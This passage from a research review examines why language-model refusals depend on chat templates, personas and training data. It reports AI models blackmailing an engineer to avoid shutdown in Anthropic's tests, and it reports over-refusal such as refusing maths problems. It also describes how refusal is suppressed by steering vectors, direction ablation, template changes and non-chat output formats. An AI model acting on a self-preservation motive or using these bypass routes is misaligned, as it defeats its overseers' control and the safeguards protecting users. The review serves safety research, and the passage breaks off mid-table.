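Lu and colleagues also tried changing activations only when they fell too far from the assistant. If v is the axis and τ a typical level along it, activation capping is

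$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

which leaves h alone above τ and raises it to τ otherwise. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. The position on the axis is far from a full explanation of harm, though. In Qwen 3 32B, roles as different as an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

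Models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding but moved away from it in emotional and philosophical ones. Losing the persona therefore probably doesn't explain weaker refusal in coding tasks, although the coding conversations were ordinary chats that did not involve running tools.

### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, make the stronger claim that persona controls whether a model expresses a refusal it has already computed. They computed a persona vector, the difference between a model's activations under "compliant" and non-compliant instructions, and added it at layer 20 while the model read and answered 313 harmful requests. In some runs they then ablated the persona direction at one layer. The harmful and "neither" columns in the table are for Llama.

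| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B refuses | Harmful reply | Neither | Qwen 2.5 7B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
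| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Steering cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but in 56.2% of cases the model neither refused nor gave a harmful reply. Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. The steered model's answers to 50 benign questions all remained coherent, so the steering did not make its output incoherent in general.

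Zhong and Li emphasise the recovery to 96.8% when they removed the persona direction at layer 20. They had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it largely undid the intervention and a recovery was to be expected. They also report that removing the direction at layer 18 had no effect, but this is not very informative because layer 18 comes before the layer where they added it.

The layer 22 result is more informative because two more layers had processed the altered activations. Removing the persona direction there still brought refusal back to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. The information needed for a refusal had therefore survived the steering, and the persona direction was still suppressing refusal. At layer 24, removing the persona direction recovered only about half of the refusals.

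This supports some kind of late gate, but it may not be a persona gate. The "compliant" instructions told the model to give complete answers and never replace them with refusals, while the opposite instructions told it to withhold information, deflect or refuse, so the resulting vector could largely represent an instruction about whether to refuse. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which suggests that it does not simply cancel that direction, but not that it represents a character trait. The experiment shows that an added vector can block refusal. It did not test removing the direction from an unsteered model, and whether ordinary changes of persona block refusal remains open.

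Zhong and Li's evidence that the model computes the refusal first is less clear. Adding the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%, while adding it at layer 14 left the rate at 2.6%. They take this to mean that the suppression happens late. But they scored 95.8% of the layer 14 replies as harmful, mainly because Llama Guard flagged them. Another judge found almost no harmful information in those replies (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3), so something else seems to have gone wrong in that condition.

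The assistant axis, measured following Lu and colleagues, had a cosine with the refusal direction of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Being in the assistant role and being about to refuse are thus largely separate in the activations, which fits the finding that steering towards the assistant mostly produced harmless answers instead of refusals. The two could still be linked, because later layers can combine unrelated directions.

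### When a model reasons before it answers

Most of these experiments used models that begin their answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can make refusal or compliance more likely. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues tested how the chain of thought affects steering in a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal.

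| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering usually failed to change the model's decision when its original reasoning was left in place. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it nearly always complied, and that reasoning alone made it comply about half the time after steering stopped. A model's own text can therefore preserve a decision that steering its activations would otherwise reverse.

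The 70% figure is harder to interpret. Removing the reasoning takes the model out of the format it was trained on, which may have weakened refusal by itself, and the study has no condition that removes the reasoning without steering. The experiment also covers only one small model.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four reasoning models and likewise found that fixing the reasoning made the final decision much more consistent. In distilled models, small differences in the first sentence could determine the decision. Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in models that do not reason, and damaged the reasoning models' general abilities. Reblitz-Richardson prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B. Text that treated the request as incriminating made the model refuse all 7 benign requests tested, and text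 that excused the request made it comply with 6 of 10 harmful ones.

The template still matters in some of these models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal through the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the template, while better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The sharp drop looks a lot like a gate at the point where the model moves from reasoning to addressing the user.

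### Why a readable signal may go unused

A model can have a harm signal without a refusal signal, or the reverse, which makes gated refusal possible. But nearly all of these experiments took place in chat, so they do not show that the conversational frame controls the connection between the two signals. Evidence from tool use is more relevant. The refusal signal was usually weaker there, but detectors fitted in chat could still identify harmful requests.

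*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports, however, that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in chat where both could be estimated, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the highest value that measurement noise allows. Its harm detector may therefore pick up some of the refusal signal too. Chua and colleagues found that how far the two directions separate depends strongly on the layer, which may be one reason for the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues.

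A signal that a detector can read may also have no influence on the reply. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses when the score w · h is high, where h is its activation and w a fixed direction. Increasing a harm signal along the direction v changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \beta v) = w \cdot h + \beta\,(w \cdot v)$$

If w and v are orthogonal, the last term is zero, so a stronger harm signal along v would not make the model refuse more often, even if a detector could measure harm along v perfectly. Real models have many more layers that could connect the two directions, and only an intervention can show whether they do.

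*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model that comes close to this case. The model had a weak harm signal in its middle layers, shared across languages, and a much larger change in its late layers when it refused. The harm and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer (cosines of at most 0.10). Adding the harm direction at layer 10 affected refusal words, but the effect faded before the output. With harm and refusal separated in this way, a model could detect harm in every language and still refuse unevenly, although this model's harm signal was also stronger in English than in Indian languages.

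The same gap between recognition and refusal appears with harmless requests. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), models given maths and coding problems with no possible answer had a readable signal that something was wrong, but none of the 50 replies in each setting was a plain refusal. That signal was nearly unrelated to the safety refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087. A chat model can also refuse without using a direction taken from its base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B still refused a harmful request after that direction was ablated, but complied when the chat model's own direction was ablated.

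*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request lowers refusal in models of several types and sizes. Requests for a schema or a tool call usually contain more instructions than a chat question, so competition between following instructions and refusing could explain some of the lost refusals. A model could therefore represent harm and still fail to refuse without having a separate refusal mechanism for each frame.

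Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment on Olmo 3 is the best attempt to find out what refusal uses. It used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments, and swapped only the part of the activation along a set of moral directions. With 16 directions, the swap reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment and 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect, so the extra moral information seems to have added nothing to refusal. With only 42 pairs, the gap between judgment and refusal is uncertain.

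Ablation gave a similar result. Removing Olmo 3's refusal direction reduced refusal from 25% to zero but barely changed the accuracy of its moral judgments, which went from 75% to 73%. Removing Llama 3.1's refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, and in the patching experiment moral information affected its refusals about as much as its judgments. The two models evidently differ in how much of the information they represent about a request affects whether they refuse, and a harm detector that worked equally well on both would not reveal this difference.

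## How training data decides what refusal attaches to

Moral information about a request had less effect on refusal in Olmo 3 than in Llama 3.1, and differences in training data may explain why. Besides involving harm, refusal examples tend to open with the same apology, use the same template and repeat the same kinds of request. A model can lower its loss by learning any of these regularities. Several recent experiments change one of them at a time and measure the effect on refusal.

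### The apology and the reasons after it

Kim and Kim tested many other versions of the refusal besides the two described earlier. They moved the stock statement to the middle or end of the reply, varied its wording, and replaced it with a neutral phrase. The requests and the general instructions stayed the same in every version. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful requests in the last column come from the MaliciousInstruct test set.

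| Replies to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Stock statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 3% |
| Stock statement at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 different statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
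| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66% | 2% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

The neutral phrase, "Thank you for asking!", gave the most surprising result. Adding it to the rationales cut the share of safe questions answered from 71% to 44%, though it has nothing to do with safety. In the safety examples, the phrase always came before an explanation of some danger, so a model that wrote the phrase presumably went on to explain a danger. Labunets's calculation would predict this, because identical first tokens push the model in the same direction whatever they mean.

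In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock statement only to replies where the request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot", which was about 51 of the 256 safety examples. The model trained with "shoot" answered 72% of safe questions containing that word, down from 88%, while models trained with other chosen words still answered 88% to 90%. The share of safe money questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% with each of the other four words, so most of that drop had some other cause.

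Leaving out the statement seems to reduce safety only slightly. Harmful compliance was slightly higher without it on MaliciousInstruct, but across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts it averaged 20% with the rationale alone and 21% with both parts. The effect on safe questions also appears without training. When Kim and Kim put a few example exchanges, two of them about safety, in the base model's prompt, the model answered 81% of XSTest's safe questions if the safety examples contained only rationales and 52% if they also contained the statement.

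These experiments all test which requests a model refuses in chat. Training on rationales may not make a model refuse more reliably when it has to fill in a JSON record, because a rationale is still prose that an assistant writes to a user.

### Refusing maths problems

Xue and colleagues call the harmless part of a harmful training request a refusal trigger. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, the triggers include "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Refusal training made an uncensored Llama 3 refuse most triggers even with the harmful part removed. It also made the model refuse requests with no visible connection to the training examples.

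| Training of the uncensored Llama 3 | Maths problems refused | Database (SQL) tasks refused | Alarming but safe requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and 248 benign examples built from the triggers | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

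Grade-school maths problems contain no harm or alarming words, so neither can explain a 95.8% refusal rate. The 248 matched examples worked far better than the 22,000 general ones, probably because they resembled the harmful requests in everything except the harm. The model then had to use the harm, or something close to it, to decide whether to refuse. Results from the multiple-choice training pilot also suggested this.

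Even with matched data, the model refused more often than the untrained model on all five benign tests, and it fulfilled more harmful requests than when trained on the general data. These rates are rough because they come from phrase searches.

The training method also matters. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the same general examples, the model refused none of the maths problems and 2.1% of the database tasks, but still refused 98.5% of the safe requests that sounded alarming. Their reinforcement learning penalises departures from the original model, which may be why refusal spread less widely.

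### Three ways to train refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three base models. Ordinary supervised training uses requests and replies. Reasoning-augmented training adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO, a form of preference training, teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. The table gives harmful compliance on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and on StrongREJECT requests in seven forms, as well as over-refusal on XSTest.

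| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
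| Qwen3 8B | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models without making them clearly less safe. This agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that explanations of a specific danger help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC, which trains the internal signals directly, reduced both kinds of error. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal by matching phrases, which could miss some refusals at the end of a chain of reasoning.

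ORPO was the safest method on nearly every test, but the comparison is not as controlled as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The two supervised methods used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so they built a different set of 11,179 prompts by matching those 4,000 with the original BeaverTails data. A larger share of safety examples could reduce harmful compliance with any method. The results also vary somewhat by chance. When they ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice, its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

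How much a change of register weakens refusal seems to depend on both the model and the training method. The supervised Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable when a harmful request asked for a role-play or an encyclopedia article, both of which replace the assistant's usual register. The versions trained with reasoning or ORPO were less vulnerable. Qwen was less vulnerable to these forms of request and more vulnerable to encoded text.

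The methods group differently when compared by the refusal directions they produced inside the models. In all three models, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. Reasoning may have taught the models to arrive at refusal in a different way, but all the training examples were still replies to a user.

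### Losing refusals to harmless training data

Training can also weaken refusal without a single harmful example. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's predictions. They used about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers, and the loss

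$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{answers}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the first term rewards the student for predicting the reference answer and the second for matching the teacher's probabilities. The students were chat models that already refused harmful requests. One version of the data used each model's chat template. The other had the same content under plain headings for the instruction and the response.

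Chat-format training eroded refusal more. The researchers normally tested the students with the chat template but also ran a test in the plain format. The table gives harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench.

| Student | Test format | Before distillation | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
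| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plain | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Chat | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Plain | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Even before distillation, each model complied 4 to 9 percentage points more often without its template. The gap was larger for Llama on HarmBench, where compliance rose from 12.2% to 35.4%. These models' refusals therefore depended partly on template tokens, although the plain format still contains an instruction and a request for a response.

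Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in the plain format and deploying the model with its chat template. That would preserve most of the refusals in chat, where the table shows that plain-format training barely changed SORRY-Bench results. But the same training raised harmful compliance in the plain format by 13 to 21 points, an increase that testing only in chat would miss. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* had also found that much of the loss of refusals was limited to the format of the training data.

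Chat-format training did damage more widely, affecting both test formats in all three models. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that harmless chat examples overwrite the association between role markers and refusal. If refusal in the plain format relies on some of the same mechanisms, it would weaken too, but their experiments do not test this.

Their internal measurements fit the results in chat. The cosine similarity between a student's refusal directions before and after distillation was 0.97 to 0.99 with plain-format training and 0.53 to 0.75 with chat-format training. But they took these measurements with the chat template in place, so a nearly unchanged direction is weak evidence about the refusals that the students lost in the plain format.

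### Was it the student's template?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the lost refusals, and that the teacher's matters much less. They separated the two effects by giving the student and the teacher different formats in some runs. These are the harmful compliance rates, tested in chat.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
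|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

If the student's template were the main cause, changing it to chat should raise harmful compliance whichever format the teacher used. With a plain-format teacher it lowered compliance, by 16.4 points in Llama and 0.9 in Gemma. With a chat-format teacher it raised compliance by 28.3 and 34.5 points. The difference between the two effects is the interaction

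$$I = (Y_{cc} - Y_{pc}) - (Y_{cp} - Y_{pp})$$

where Y is the compliance rate, the first subscript is the student's format (c for chat, p for plain) and the second is the teacher's. It comes to 44.7 points for Llama and 35.3 for Gemma. The large losses required both models to use the chat format, so this experiment does not single out the student's template. Elsewhere in the paper, Budathoki and colleagues also describe the matching formats as the main source of the damage.

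The mismatched students may have learned less, because a teacher's outputs in one format are poor training targets for a student using another. Task scores would help settle this, but the comparison includes only safety results. The Llama figure of 29.8% for two plain formats is also suspicious, because the corresponding rate was about 12.5% with two other distillation losses.

Ordinary supervised training, which has no teacher, provides better evidence that the student's template matters. In Llama, harmful compliance on HarmBench was 22.5% after chat-format training and 12.2% after plain-format training. In Qwen, the rates were 31.9% and 17.8%. Gemma complied less after chat-format training on HarmBench (13.3%, compared with 20.4% after plain-format training), but its chat-format version did much worse on SORRY-Bench. The student's format can therefore matter by itself, but it is still unclear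 how much it contributes to the damage from distillation.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to make refusal depend on the content of the answer. Besides using the reward described earlier, it changed the safety policy that defines an acceptable answer. The policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a user seemed to want instructions, but now depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which is close to the idea of added harm in the discussion of translation. For example, a general account of how car thieves operate can be acceptable, but a detailed procedure is not.

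A supervised stage first teaches the model to reason about the policy and choose between a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative. The reinforcement learning stage then applies the reward. A refusal can still earn a high reward if it is useful, for example by pointing the user to proper training or a manufacturer's manual.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, similar in set-up to o4-mini. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the replies. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies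 to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe replies was also a third lower for the safe-completion model. Because the two models were so similar, this is good evidence that the training method caused the improvement.

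The request still matters. Both graders see the prompt as well as the answer, and the policy tells the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. Some dependence on the request is unavoidable, because the same paragraph about locks can be harmless in a lesson and dangerous in a reply to someone planning a burglary.

### Does judging output in chat help anywhere else?

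The safe-completion reward scores an assistant's reply to a user. If every training prompt is a conversation, a model that withholds harmful content everywhere receives no more reward than one that withholds it only in chat.

There is still reason to expect some transfer. To earn the safe-completion reward, a model must predict whether the details it is about to write would be dangerous, and that prediction would also be useful in a tool call or a function. Refusal training often requires only recognising a suspicious request. Decoupled Refusal Training carried over to text without the chat template, but it supervises refusal at every position in a reply, whereas safe-completion training scores only the final answer.

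GPT-5's results on other tests suggest that transfer is incomplete. In the multiple-choice study by Chen and colleagues, it complied with one set of machine-written harmful questions far more often when it had to choose an answer than when the questions were open. The study used a broad measure of compliance and had no refusal-trained version of GPT-5 for comparison, but the gap is hard to explain if the model had learned to judge its output the same way on every task. The OpenAI experiments compared the two training methods only on chat prompts.

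### A persona in the pretraining data

If refusals depend on the conversational frame because all the refusal examples are conversations, developers could put some in other kinds of text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a 35-article constitution on topics such as honesty, harm and autonomy, and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on web documents. A special assistant token marked the start of each reflection.

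The main models have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers added a reflection to every document that a classifier flagged as harmful and to an equally large sample of benign documents. Together, these documents made up about 10% of the total. Each reflection appeared at a random point in its document and responded only to the text before it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data.

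To test whether timing matters, Minder and colleagues trained one model with reflections from the start, one with reflections only in the last stage of pretraining, and one with both. They also trained an ordinary model and one that did not learn from the harmful documents. They then trained all five on the same 300,000 chat examples, a tenth of them about safety. The replies in these examples expressed the same persona as the reflections.

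The early reflections clearly improved results on value tests. On questions with four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution, the model with reflections from the start chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. It also chose the risky option 18.2 percentage points less often on a separate set of moral dilemmas about AI behaviour. Late reflections alone did little on either test, but they improved resistance to jailbreaks at least as much as early ones did.

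Pretraining alone did not produce this effect. Just before training on the chat examples, the two models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference that could be chance. Most of the advantage on the dilemmas also disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the original replies from the source datasets instead of chat replies that matched the persona. Using the special assistant token in the chat template made little difference, so the link between the assistant and the earlier reflections came mainly from the kind of reply it learned to give.

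One experiment shows more directly that learning from web documents carried over into chat. The researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for it. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited it.

In the smaller models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, early reflections improved the result on the dilemmas by only 2.2 points, compared with 18.2 points in the larger ones. The increase with size is encouraging, but both sizes are tiny compared with commercial models, and each result comes from a single training run.

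### Refusal broke when the template changed

Minder and colleagues then changed the chat template without retraining the models. Refusal broke down in all of them, most in those with reflections. Scores on the two value tests barely changed, and general ability changed by at most 3 points. The researchers conclude that values lie deeper than refusals.

The paper describes the change differently in two places. According to the main text, the researchers replaced the special assistant token with the ordinary word "assistant". According to an appendix, they replaced the whole template with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and put five short exchanges before the test prompt, such as a question and answer about the capital of France. The reported results probably come from the appendix's version, because the appendix includes the exact text and the paper elsewhere refers to removing the template.

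The five exchanges change much more than swapping one token would. They show an assistant that answers every question immediately in a single sentence, which gives the model both a style and a pattern of compliance to continue. If the token swap alone had broken refusal, that would be strong evidence that refusal depended on the token. A fair control would keep the original template and add the same five exchanges.

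The two kinds of result also come from different measurements. For the value tests, the researchers did not let the models write an answer. They showed each set of four options in four different orders and added up the log-probabilities:

$$s(o) = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r(o)$$

Here ℓ_r(o) is the log-probability of the letter next to option o in order r, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. This scoring method was sensible for small models that otherwise picked the first letter about 95% of the time. But with it, a change in how a model writes replies may not change its score.

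For most of the jailbreak tests, the models wrote five replies to each request, and one harmful reply was enough to count as a failure. If each reply is harmful with probability p, and the replies are independent, the failure rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

If p rose from 2% to 20%, this rate would rise from about 10% to 67%. So the test for refusal was much more sensitive than the test for values. If the researchers had asked the models to choose between declining and answering harmful requests, they might have found that the models kept their preference for declining too.

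That would resemble gated refusal, where the model still makes the right judgment but no longer refuses. The value tests can't confirm this because they measure which action a model prefers in a dilemma, not whether it recognises a harmful request.

Still, the training data suggest why refusals might be more fragile. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety conversations in the chat examples from 0% to 60%, jailbreak resistance improved sharply with the first few percent and then levelled off, while the value scores hardly changed. The refusals seem to come mostly from these conversations, which all used one template, whereas the reflections appeared in 51 million documents of many kinds. That variety could have protected the values, but no experiment in the paper gives refusal examples the same variety.

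Early training did not stop later training from weakening refusals either. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models complied with between 20% and 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%.

### From advice to action in Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer between unlike situations in much larger models. Earlier tests at Anthropic had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary of the work, attributes the behaviour to pretraining and says that the usual chat-based feedback data did not cover tool use by an agent. This is another example of mismatched generalization, here affecting a model's own conduct.

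According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on similar dilemmas with good behaviour in the replies reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the replies also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. Written reasons also made a considerable difference in the smaller experiments on refusal.

A second dataset resembled the test much less. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The model advises the user but faces no dilemma itself. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. Training on examples of an assistant talking to a user can therefore change what a model does when it acts on its own, which is a bigger change of setting than a new output format.

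Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Those models differ in many other ways, and newer ones may recognise a well-known test, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence of the training data's effect.

Avoiding blackmail also differs from refusing a user. In the blackmail test, the model must resist a harmful way of pursuing its own goal. When a user asks for malicious code, the task itself is harmful, and the model has to give up being helpful to avoid it. Training on ethical advice might also improve refusal in code and tool calls, but the blackmail results do not measure that.

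## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

To find out whether training in one setting improves refusal in another, researchers have to hold nearly everything else constant, which most comparisons so far have not done. Three experiments that could do better already exist in part: a matched behavioural test, a training test that leaves out whole formats, and a test that follows the model's harm signal from one frame to another.

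### A matched behavioural test

The test needs pairs of harmful and benign requests that differ as little as possible. XSTest is a good example, because Röttger and colleagues made each unsafe question by minimally editing a safe one, such as by changing "killing a Python process" to "killing a person". Each request should also come in an alarming and a mild wording, because otherwise a model that reacts to alarming words could be mistaken for one that reacts to harm.

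Every version then appears in chat and in one other frame, such as a JSON record. Complying must be equally harmful in both. An experimenter could ask for a short answer covering three points in the chat version and a record with those three points as fields in the JSON version, then remove the formatting from sample answers and have people rate how harmful they are.

The record also needs a field where the model can decline, since a schema without one can make refusal impossible. Mentioning that field might make refusal more likely, so the chat prompt should include the same sentence about declining. One grader should score both frames and record refusals and harmful answers separately, so that a garbled record counts as neither.

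Testing several wordings of each task would also help. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over to controlling a robot, but it had only one wording per task and few trials per condition.

### The transfer ratio

Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and B the rate on benign ones. The transfer ratio compares the gap between them in a new frame f with the gap in chat:

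$$T_f = \frac{H_f - B_f}{H_{\text{chat}} - B_{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model separates harmful from benign requests as well in the new frame as in chat, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all in the new frame. The figures below are invented and describe three models that behave identically in chat but differ in JSON.

| Model and frame | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Gap | Transfer ratio |
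|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, chat | 90% | 3% | 87 points | |
| A, JSON | 85% | 3% | 82 points | 0.94 |
| B, JSON | 30% | 1% | 29 points | 0.33 |
| C, JSON | 88% | 60% | 28 points | 0.32 |

B and C have almost the same ratio but fail in opposite ways. B has mostly stopped refusing, as frame-bound or gated refusal predicts. C refuses nearly all harmful prompts but also most harmless ones, so the format itself probably triggers its refusals. Llama behaved similarly when Chen and colleagues trained it only on harmful multiple-choice questions.

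C would look like the safest of the three if a study reported only the refusal rate on harmful requests, and B and C would look equivalent if it reported only the ratio. A study therefore needs to report both refusal rates along with the ratio.

With 300 harmful and 300 benign requests in each frame, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±0.07 for A and ±0.06 for B, so A's result would be compatible with perfect transfer. The ratio also becomes unstable if the model barely separates harmful from benign requests in chat, because the denominator is then small.

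### Answering with a box instead of a sentence

The closest existing version of this test uses images. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept pictures and text. They built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asks for a written answer, and the other asks the model to mark the answer on the picture with a point or a box. Robots and programs that operate a computer screen can act on such marks directly.

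All five models refused less often when they had to mark the picture. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for direct harm and from 75.9% to 16.7% for questions that invite a stereotype. The study also includes benign requests for both tests, so transfer ratios can be calculated for the two models with a complete set of published rates.

| Model | Test | Written answer: harmful / benign refused | Box: harmful / benign refused | Transfer ratio |
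|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Direct harm | 78.0% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 1.0% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Stereotypes | 88.8% / 1.3% | 15.0% / 0.3% | 0.17 |
| VisionReasoner 7B | Direct harm | 41.0% / 0.3% | 3.9% / 0.0% | 0.10 |
| VisionReasoner 7B | Stereotypes | 86.1% / 2.3% | 0.6% / 1.0% | About 0 |

These models fail like B. One judge model scored both kinds of reply. The researchers also gave the models a way to decline by telling them that they could return placeholder coordinates. Qwen's refusal rate for directly harmful requests then rose to 39.5%, but its rate for stereotype requests fell slightly, to 11.8%, and VisionReasoner's refusal rate stayed below 5%. The lack of a way to decline therefore explains only part of the gap.

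The study is weaker at keeping harm equal between boxes and written answers. A box gives only a location, whereas a written answer can add advice, so a model whose refusals depended only on its output might reasonably refuse boxes less often. This difference seems unlikely to explain ratios this low, especially for stereotypes, where picking out a person is itself the harm.

VisionReasoner also writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, this reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked a target in more than 99% of cases. The model often detected the problem but still marked a target, as gated refusal predicts.

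### Training refusal in two frames at once

A behavioural test on a finished model can't show where a gap came from. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its results could come from pretraining, safety training, tool-use training or some combination. To find the source, researchers can start with a model that follows instructions but has seen as few refusals as possible, then control which refusals it learns.

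The design below uses three kinds of harm and three frames. The model learns to refuse fraud only in chat and stalking only in JSON.

| Harm | Chat | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
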